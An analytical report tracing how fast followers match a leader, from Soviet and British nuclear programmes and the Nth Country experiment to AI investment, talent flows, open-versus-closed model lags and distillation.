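Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947. Problems with the first plutonium-production reactor closed it for a year, and the Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. Americans were surprised that it came so soon. In November 1945 Groves had told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Five days before the test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date, according to its own history. Gordin points out that Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down but hadn't allowed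 for Stalin's ability to force a ruined economy to serve one project.

Espionage helped less with the hydrogen bomb. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American idea, and the Soviets set up two groups to study the problem. Only Zeldovich's group saw the stolen material, but the design the Soviets tested in 1953 came from Andrei Sakharov, a physicist in the other group. Meanwhile, the Americans had replaced the stolen idea with a better one. Sakharov and Zeldovich found their own equivalent after Soviet aircraft collected debris from American tests in 1954. Holloway says the debris showed that the Americans had a thermonuclear weapon but did not reveal how it worked.

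### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s, American officials wanted to know whether a small country could design a bomb without spies. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, gave the task to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and James Frank, 1969) describes the rules. The physicists could read only unclassified literature. They could ask Livermore's staff to run calculations and experiments, but the staff could use only public methods and could not volunteer information. All communication was in writing so that the staff's facial expressions would not give anything away.

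The physicists could have designed a uranium gun much sooner, but they chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent writing reports. Livermore then gave them the results of a hypothetical test. Frank, who had helped oversee the experiment, told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima (National Security Archive, 2025).

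*Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes the official report as finding essentially no secrets left in designing nuclear weapons. The experiment supports that for a basic fission bomb. The physicists knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published research that Los Alamos had lacked. But they were also in the top quarter of new American physics doctorates, and when asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The physicists did not think they could design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing one.

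The experiment deliberately left out engineering, manufacture and the production of plutonium. A report for the project estimated that a reactor and processing plants big enough for five to ten bombs a year would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment could not show how long a small country would take to turn the design into a weapon.

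### What written descriptions leave out

The sociologist Harry Collins found a case where even a published design wasn't enough. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that no laboratory in his study had succeeded using published information alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with somebody who had already built the laser, and talking to a go-between who hadn't built it didn't help. Collins concluded that builders relied on tacit knowledge.

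MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if all the experienced designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented". People could still build them, but would have to rediscover much of what the designers had known.

Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from Los Alamos. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Three years later the laboratory had some 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. Even in the 1980s, designers thought a computer prediction was "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 percent of it, and they relied on judgement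 they had developed through years of tests.

Some later programmes support the argument. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a bomb design that China had already tested, yet Pakistan needed several years to master implosion. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but after some fifteen years it still had no practical design. One inspector thought its planned bomb might go off if it fell from a desk. Iraq lacked skilled people, although an Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 had also set it back.

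More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory to help Britain copy the American bomb. They still had to work out how to make crucibles that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. In 1944 planners had expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff. Britain took five years, a year longer than the Soviets, even though the Soviet programme had no Los Alamos veterans. Britain had less money for producing plutonium, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. Its scientists' experience evidently didn't make up for these shortages.

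The first test by each country that followed the United States also seems to have succeeded. That would be surprising if the necessary skills were almost impossible to recreate, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept it as evidence against the strongest version of their view. They also concede that one can't tell from the histories how long design alone takes, because every country was producing its own uranium or plutonium at the same time. Even after a long break in weapons work, people would know that a bomb was possible, and the nuclear power industry would preserve some of the skills.

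### From the bomb to AI

A public demonstration of AGI would show that AGI can be built, as Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could be. But people might disagree for months about whether a new system was AGI, while Hiroshima left no doubt that the bomb worked. The news would also change less for the leading AI companies than Hiroshima did for the Soviet Union, because they are already spending heavily on AI, and the Soviet Union was not yet spending heavily on a bomb in early 1945.

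The description that Fuchs stole is most like an AI developer's training code and notes on its methods. Ord guesses that key ideas would leak from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos within about two months to two years. A rival copying an AI project might save more from such a leak than the Soviets did, because experiments take up most of an AI laboratory's computing budget, while research and design took only 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget.

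The need for uranium mines and reactors held the Soviets back, and the equivalents for AGI are chips and data centres. A follower can't prospect for chips as the Soviets did for uranium, and making advanced chips is much harder than mining ore. But a developer can reuse or rent chips, while a bomb uses up its plutonium when it explodes.

Training a large model takes practice, as casting explosives for the bomb did. But a rival copying an AI project may be able to hire people who have already trained one, whereas the Soviet bomb programme never employed anyone from the Manhattan Project.

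Model weights have no close counterpart in the history of the bomb. The Soviets had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb before the Americans tested it, but needed another four years to make one. A thief who takes a model's weights has the working product and can copy it at almost no cost. The equivalent would be stealing a bomb and being able to duplicate its plutonium for almost nothing. The thief could not learn from the weights how to train a better model, but the stolen model might help work that out if it were capable enough.

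## How a demonstrated success moves money and talent

Most AI developers raise money from investors who want a profit, which Stalin didn't need from the Soviet bomb project. When one developer succeeds, investors learn that AGI can be built, which makes a second attempt less risky, but by then the first developer may have taken most of the customers.

### When a second project is worth funding

Suppose a project to build AGI costs $10 billion and would pay $60 billion if it worked, and investors put its chance of success at 10 percent. On average it would bring in $6 billion, a loss of $4 billion, so an investor who cares only about profit will refuse. Somebody else funds it anyway, and it works. Investors now give a second project, which also costs $10 billion, a 60 percent chance. The second project would have to share the market, so success would pay only $30 billion, but on average it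 would bring in $18 billion, a gain of $8 billion.

A project breaks even when its prize equals its cost divided by its chance of success. The first project needed a prize of $100 billion, while the second needs about $16.7 billion. If the first success left a newcomer less than that, it would deter the second project despite having proved that AGI was possible.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as some variations on the example show:

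| Who is deciding | Chance of success | Prize | Cost | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sceptic, before the first success | 10% | $60bn | $10bn | −$4bn |
| A second entrant | 60% | $30bn | $10bn | $8bn |
| A second entrant paying double for chips and staff | 60% | $30bn | $20bn | −$2bn |
| A third entrant, if the prize halves again | 60% | $15bn | $10bn | −$1bn |
| A believer, before the first success | 50% | $60bn | $10bn | $20bn |

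A third company stays out unless the second success raises its own chance of succeeding above two-thirds. The believer would have invested anyway, and a rival's success lowers its average gain from $20 billion to $8 billion, the same as for any other second entrant. Today's leading AI companies are more like the believer than the sceptic, so news that somebody had built AGI would mainly attract people who had stayed out of the field. If Cohen and Levinthal are right about absorptive capacity, those people would be the least prepared to copy it.

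### When a state might launch a crash programme

A government may fund AGI without caring whether it makes a profit. John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas argued in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) that states might suddenly start spending enormous sums on AGI, perhaps before anybody had built it. Their argument depends on a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them all at once. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what the parts of the problem were. By 1942 physicists did know, so more money could speed up the work.

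Levin and Maas call the equivalent stage for AGI a runway. A state that reached it could "sprint", spending at the peak rate of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme, which was about 0.4 percent of American GDP, or some $80 billion a year when they wrote. They imagined a sprint finishing in roughly four to eight years what would otherwise take more than a decade. A government that could sprint would realise that its rivals could too, and it might start early to avoid coming second, even if it was unsure that the science was ready. The American defence agency DARPA had already made that mistake once, when it spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what Levin and Maas regard as an attempt at AGI, with only a primitive idea of what AGI would require.

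A working AGI in another country would remove much of this doubt, so it would probably set off a sprint if one had not already begun. Whether the money helped would depend on how the first project had succeeded. Levin and Maas allow that there may be no runway, because one last theoretical breakthrough, almost free to implement, might turn existing technology into AGI. A state could not simply buy that breakthrough, and once it knew the breakthrough, it might need little more than the machines it already had.

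Companies now have the sums that Levin and Maas thought only states could afford. They noted in 2020 that no AI laboratory had multibillion-dollar annual funding. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that Meta planned capital spending of $115–135 billion in 2026, up from $72 billion in 2025, mainly to support its new AI laboratory. According to Epoch AI, the construction of American data centres now exceeds the Manhattan Project and Apollo at their peaks. Levin and Maas defined a sprint as 10 to 100 times the size of existing projects, but ten times Meta's budget would be more than $1 trillion a year. A government would now find it difficult to outspend the companies by that much, though it might pool their chips or fund a company that was falling behind.

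Levin and Maas also suggested watching for sudden increases in funding, as a sign that insiders had found ways to use the money. By that test, the companies think spending can speed up progress towards AGI. The test has become less reliable since 2020, because developers also need money for data centres to serve paying customers.

### After ChatGPT, o1 and R1

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and investors soon put money into both OpenAI and its competitors. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and in January 2023 it reportedly agreed to invest another $10 billion. The French company Mistral AI raised €105 million that June, when it was a few weeks old. In September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. The timing suggests that ChatGPT's popularity contributed a lot to these investments, although investors were also reacting to better models from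 several companies.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and rivals seem to have responded mainly by redirecting people and computers they already had. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models think for longer by mid-2024. These laboratories already believed in the approach, and several had their own reasoning models within months of o1's release.

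DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and investors at first took it as a reason to spend less. If a Chinese company could nearly match OpenAI's o1 with so little computing power, perhaps the leaders were buying too many chips. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. But shares in AI infrastructure soon recovered, and about two months later OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round. R1 had a more lasting effect on other Chinese developers' strategies. According to Epoch AI, several of them followed DeepSeek in releasing open-weight models, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed ones, citing DeepSeek as a reason.

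### Staff who leave to compete

Investors can also back people who have worked for the leader. A group of former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and by November 2026 its stock market value was slightly higher than OpenAI's private valuation. Later founders raised large sums before they had anything to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025.

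A success thus increases how much money the leader's staff could raise if they left, whatever secrets they took. These are famous people, however, so their funding is weak evidence of what an ordinary engineer could raise. Anthropic also needed five years and a great deal of money from larger companies to overtake OpenAI.

### Meta's hiring drive

Meta already had money, chips and a well-known AI laboratory, but many people considered Llama 4, the model it released in April 2025, a failure. That June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta, trying to catch up with OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, offered leading researchers up to $300 million over four years. A package of that size would pay for about 200 junior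 researchers at OpenAI.

At least ten of these offers reportedly went to OpenAI employees, some of whom doubted they would have as much influence at Meta (The Decoder, 2025). A Meta spokesman said people had misrepresented the company's pay packages. OpenAI nevertheless began paying its own staff more after several left for Meta, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. A scramble to copy the leader can thus raise everyone's costs, as in the third row of the table. Meta could afford the higher wages more easily than a start-up or a university.

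Meta's new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It scored 89.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, while the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 92.7 and 94.3 percent (Kahn 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta published these figures itself, and it had previously boosted Llama 4's scores by testing special, unreleased versions.

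Independent testers supported Meta's claims for a later version, Muse Spark 1.3. In September 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only two of Anthropic's models and ahead of all of OpenAI's, according to Wheatley's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The following month Meta released a larger model, trained in a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power. Meta calls this a frontier model in *Muse Wonder* (2026) and says it had begun rebuilding its AI work 14 months earlier.

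Meta took about 17 months to get from a failed model to third place on one broad index. Nobody can tell how much the new staff contributed, because Meta was also spending far more on computing. Few other companies could have done the same, so Meta's recovery is better evidence that a rich company can return to the frontier by spending heavily than that success spreads resources widely.

### Recruiting in secret

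Bergal worried that secrecy would make recruiting harder, but Meta hired heavily while becoming less open. It had released the weights of its earlier models, but not Muse Spark's. High pay may make up for the loss of openness. If so, secrecy would hurt recruiting more at companies that can't pay as much.

A company that needs outside money can't keep everything secret. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to publish its accounts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and almost $900 billion in spending commitments. Every rival and government could see from these figures how profitable an equally good model might be, although the figures don't help anyone train one.

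### How success enriches the leader

Anthropic's annualized sales in the third quarter were about $68 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reports that OpenAI's were nearly $50 billion in September and that the company expected $70 billion by the end of 2026. A company with this much revenue can pay for more chips and staff and can borrow or sell shares on better terms.

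Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). CBS News put the company's value at more than $2 trillion at its peak on the first day of trading, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion at the close. The share price fell only about 16 percent between the peak and the close, so the two reports presumably counted the shares differently.

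OpenAI had a harder time raising money. In September it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). In early November it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Private funding rounds and public share sales attract different investors, so this is only weak evidence that investors prefer the leading company.

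Some of the companies best able to copy a leader invest in it instead. Google competes with Anthropic but also supplies it with computing, and Google and Amazon each own more than $100 billion of its shares. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD agreed to put another $26 billion into Anthropic's share sale (Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, citing CNBC). For a company like Google, buying part of a rival is a hedge against its own models falling behind.

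American laboratories also pay more than Chinese ones, which favours the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. It suspects the gap is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects money to decide how long followers can keep up. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he writes that "only real AI revenue begets more investment". He predicts that Chinese developers of open-weight models will run short of funding first, perhaps before the end of 2026, and that their models will show the effects three to nine months later. These developers have to convince investors that they are keeping up, which Lambert thinks is one reason they focus slightly more on benchmark scores. As reinforcement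 learning becomes more important, the leaders may also benefit from having many customers who use their models for real work, because they can see which tasks the models fail at and train them on those tasks.

But Lambert was surprised that the leading closed models had not pulled further ahead by the middle of 2026, given how much more their developers spend on computing.

### Cheap copies and stolen models

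Cheap copies could weaken the leaders by taking their customers. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear among investors that open-weight models will become good enough, at a fraction of the price, to turn AI models into a commodity and ruin the leaders' profit margins. By August 2026 Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing twice as much text each day as OpenAI's interface for developers had handled in late March. Meta was also putting pressure on prices, and in July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company was focusing on strong models "at very low cost", according to Fortune (2026).

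If investors expected copies to take most of the profit, they would fund fewer expensive advances, leaving followers less to copy. So far the leaders' sales have kept growing. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion, nearly all of it added since May 2025, even though open models were catching up faster than before. For daily work, they preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 to Kimi K3, an open model that scored higher on their benchmarks, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around its model.

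Theft ought to worry investors even more. In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan wrote that if anybody could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, and only philanthropists would pay for AGI. If theft were impossible, the winner might dominate everyone else, and companies and states would have an enormous incentive to race. Jordan thought several governments could probably steal models from the leading companies, yet investors had just given OpenAI $40 billion to build AGI.

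A prize that might be stolen can still be worth paying for. Take the believer in the table, who would spend $10 billion for what they expect is a 50 percent chance of winning $60 billion, and suppose that theft would destroy nine-tenths of the prize. The believer would still break even with about a 74 percent chance of theft. Theft may also destroy much less of the prize. A foreign government that stole a model might use it for defence or research without taking any of the developer's customers, and a thief who wanted to sell it would need chips to run it. Investors can also make money long before AGI exists, as Anthropic's have done.

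### When money spreads and when it concentrates

Money is most likely to spread to rivals if the success surprises people and the leader has not yet earned much from it. ChatGPT, for example, gave investors who had paid little attention to language models a reason to fund them, and OpenAI did not yet have enough revenue to outspend everyone. The leader gains more if it already sells the product widely, because its income can grow faster than rivals can raise money. The situation in late 2026 is closer to this second case.

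Eager investors can fund both the leader and several followers, but if they become nervous, the followers with the least revenue will probably lose their funding first. By November 2026 investors were already worried about how much money was going into AI, and about whether higher interest rates would make borrowing too expensive for some data-centre developers.

AGI would surprise the leading companies less than the general public, and it could start earning money almost immediately. Both would favour the leader over small private followers. Meta's recovery suggests that a few very rich companies could still pay to catch up, as long as enough of the market remained for them. Customers may help keep part of the market open because they don't want to depend on one supplier. Lambert expects this concern to lead governments and large organisations to find new ways to fund open models.

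If private investors abandon a follower, states are the most likely source of money. In the example, the second entrant's prize fell because it had to share a market. But a government that feared a rival's AGI might value its own more once the rival had one, and it could keep funding the project long after a company would have given up.

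## How long AI breakthroughs have taken to match

Money lets a rival start copying, but the leader keeps its advantage while the rival catches up. AI developers have matched one another's breakthroughs often enough for us to estimate roughly how long this takes, but the estimate depends on which developer is following and how we measure the delay.

### GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, it didn't release the weights or training code. But its paper gave the network's design and size, the main training settings and an outline of the data, and an earlier OpenAI paper had set out the scaling laws. DeepMind could therefore follow most of OpenAI's method and, by Cottier's account, had built a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta had the same information but took 23 months. It didn't begin its final training run until the autumn of 2021, so most of the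 delay came before that run.

The academics who copied AlphaFold 2 had less information to work from. In November 2020 DeepMind's program won a protein-prediction contest by a wide margin, and DeepMind outlined the method in a talk. A team led from the University of Washington used what it learned from this to build RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months. DeepMind published its full method and code only in July 2021. OpenFold, another academic project, later used that code to match AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

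OpenAI was also vague about o1. When it released a preview in September 2024, it said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and that the answers got better with more training and more time to think. It didn't explain the training in detail, and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users. But several laboratories were already working on the same idea, and DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days after the preview. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December. It scores 143 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of many benchmarks. Anthropic caught up ten weeks later with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 142, and Google followed about a month after that with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 145.

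In these three cases, the first good match took four to seven months. All three are famous successes that rivals chose to pursue, so they probably make matching look quicker than it usually is. Only the AlphaFold 2 case looks mainly like copying. DeepMind might have built something like Gopher anyway, and o1's rivals had started work before they saw o1.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

More recent measurements mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones. Anyone can test an open model, and the date its weights became public is known. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The open model's lag at release is the time from that day to the release of its weights.

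| Open-weight model | Developer | Year | Lag at release (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 2026 | 175 |

After the release, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best open model, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

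Using a different method, Epoch AI gets an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. For each day, it takes the open model with the highest ECI score and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts the open model as caught up if that model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Epoch instead requires the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag is six months.

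These choices can greatly affect the measured lag, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 from 1 January and a new one scores 110 from 1 April. On 1 May a follower releases an open model that scores 99. By Raschka's method it is four months behind, because a closed model had passed 99 on 1 January. If the open model had scored 101, it would be one month behind, because no closed model reached 101 until April. Epoch AI's main method would put it one month behind in both cases, provided that the benchmarks couldn't reliably distinguish 99 from 100. Leaders improve in jumps, so a tiny difference in a follower's score can change its lag by months. Averaging over many days, as Epoch does, makes the result less erratic.

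Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found that open models were on average 8 points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to Epoch's stricter figure than to its headline one.

### Cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same hacking tasks and finding the closed model that did about as well as the open one. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

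Both ends of the range come from AISI's tests of one Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going.

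CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity.

In the spring of 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match them. By the autumn one apparently had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks, the hardest of which neither completed. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about four months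 after Mythos 5 came out, and published the weights in November, after about five. The leaders' sudden jump therefore did not leave open models much further behind than usual.

### Why the figures differ

Developers may tune their models to suit public benchmarks by training them on similar questions, or may fail to remove the published questions from their training data. Comparing public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see, is one way to look for this. Open models' delay in matching closed ones can be measured from when a closed model first passes each multiple of 5 percent on a benchmark to when an open model does. Seventeen benchmarks give about 110 such delays. Around the spring of 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

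So Raschka's figures and the ECI may make open models look closer than they are. If private tests nearly doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag too, it would be five or six months behind instead of three. The gap could be wider still on real work, where the leaders can learn from their many customers.

But tuning may not explain the whole difference. The reasoning tests, on which open models did worst, were all private, so some of the extra delay on private tests may come from the subject tested. To keep the questions secret, people who run private tests often use open models through outside companies, whose copies can score lower than the original if they are badly configured. Some private tests were also not entirely private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, which could have raised its scores and made its followers appear further behind.

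The lag varies by subject even when one organisation does all the testing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual-reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, compared with four months on the ECI as a whole.

The choice of dates can matter as much. Raschka starts counting when the weights become public, which is the right date for somebody who wants to download the model. But a company's ability to compete doesn't depend on whether it has published its weights. Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September and Moonshot released that model in October, so Moonshot was between one and two months behind, even counting from its release date.

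The leader's dates are harder to correct, because outsiders can't see models that a developer has not released. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. When R1 appeared in January, a comparison of released models would have left out o3, a better model. Raschka and Epoch AI both acknowledge this problem. Followers can also hold models back, as DeepMind did with Gopher, but a follower that releases its best model promptly will look closer than it is to a leader that delays its releases.

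All these methods also measure only how old an achievement was when open models matched it. They leave out achievements that open models had not yet matched, so nobody can use them to predict how long Fable 5.2 will stay ahead.

### Rival closed laboratories

The leading closed developers are much closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the ECI, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched Claude Fable 5.1. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 174 and beat GPT-6 Astra's record of 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By 17 November OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

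The ranking of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 depends on the test. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed it first on a benchmark of professional work in fields such as chip design, law and finance, although Kan and colleagues thought it was bad at software engineering. The previous models had a similar split. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra the highest score yet for mathematics, but put Fable 5.1 3 points ahead of it in software. Two companies can therefore each be following the other in some subject.

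OpenAI could not have trained a copy of Fable 5.2 in eight days, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have been almost finished when Fable 5.2 came out. The two companies reached about the same level independently of each other's latest model, so this looks like parallel invention. They may still have learned from each other's earlier models, the same published research, or staff who had worked for both.

The same reasoning applies to any match that comes sooner than a copy could. Moonshot had at most two months between Fable 5.1 and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That was probably too short to build a model from scratch, but Moonshot could have adjusted one it was already building, perhaps by training it on Fable 5.1's answers. R1 is harder to interpret. It came 130 days after o1, which gave DeepSeek enough time to react, but DeepSeek might already have been working on the idea.

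Release dates may also exaggerate how close the race is. A company with a nearly finished model can hurry it out after a rival's announcement or hold it back for a few weeks to avoid being outdone, so an eight-day gap between releases doesn't mean that the two companies developed the capability eight days apart.

### Whether a stronger rival helps

If followers advance mainly by copying, they should gain more when a rival gives them more to copy, as they do in Gan's follower equation. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied a similar question using ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. LM Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, with separate ones for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

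Raman and colleagues studied 106 occasions between 2024 and 2026 when one of 12 developers replaced its best model. Developers improved most in the categories where they had been furthest behind. For every additional 10 points a developer was behind its best rival, its new model gained another 4.8 points. Some of this improvement happens by chance, because a model that was unlucky in its votes tends to be followed by one that looks better. But Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and estimated that chance would have produced only about 1 to 1.4 points.

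A developer can be far behind because its own model is weak or because its rival's is strong. When Raman and colleagues separated the two, they found that the developer's own weakness accounted for the pattern. Among developers whose old models were equally good, those with a rival 10 points stronger had new models 0.8 points weaker. That difference is well within the margin of error, so they found no evidence that a stronger rival predicts larger gains.

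One explanation is diminishing returns. A developer whose model is bad at mathematics probably has some easy improvements left, and can make them without copying anybody.

However, the result is only weak evidence against copying. The margin of error allows for a gain of up to about 1.5 points from a rival that is 10 points stronger. To isolate the rival's effect, the calculation removes whatever affected all developers and categories alike in a given quarter. If all developers learned a method from o1 that improved their models in every category at once, the calculation would miss that benefit. And because the data are observational, they can't establish what would have happened to a developer if its rivals had been weaker.

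The ratings have also moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader more than doubled. On the 17 benchmarks, by contrast, open models have fallen further behind since January 2025, when R1 brought them closest. Both can be true because the ratings come from people voting on everyday questions, who may barely notice the difference between two good answers even if one model is much better at difficult problems.

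### What a steady lag shows

According to Epoch AI, open models were an average of three months behind the best closed ones from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months behind in early 2026. The leaders sped up during that time, as they began training models to reason, so the developers of open models must have sped up by nearly as much to stay only a few months behind. Kokotajlo's hoarding project would have pulled away from its rivals, but so far no company has done that for long.

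Open models have repeatedly matched what the best closed models could do some months before, but none has been ahead across a broad range of tests. Their developers may depend on the leaders for ideas. They may also do their own research at the same speed but have started later, or have too little compute to go faster. Any of these would produce a steady lag, so only a long pause by the leaders would show which followers could keep advancing without them.

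The lead among the richest closed developers has changed several times. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can evidently each produce their own advances, and a company that falls behind for a few months can regain the lead. The pattern best fits the view that a few well-equipped rivals can keep up, with a larger group following some months later.

None of these matches involved AGI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and even the two at the top of the ECI fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Rivals could also use and study the products they matched, because the leader had put them on sale. They might take much longer to match an AGI that its developer used only internally.

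## Copying a model by training on its answers

American officials say that Chinese developers owe most of their progress to distillation, in which they train their own models on the answers of American ones. Several AI researchers think distillation gives a follower a useful start but leaves most of the work to do.

### The original method

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described distillation as a way for a company to make smaller, cheaper versions of its own models. Researchers now call the large model the teacher and the small one the student.

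A model that recognises images gives every possible label a probability. It may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times higher than the chance that it is a carrot. A student model trained only on the correct label, "BMW", learns nothing about these resemblances. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained the student on all of the first model's probabilities.

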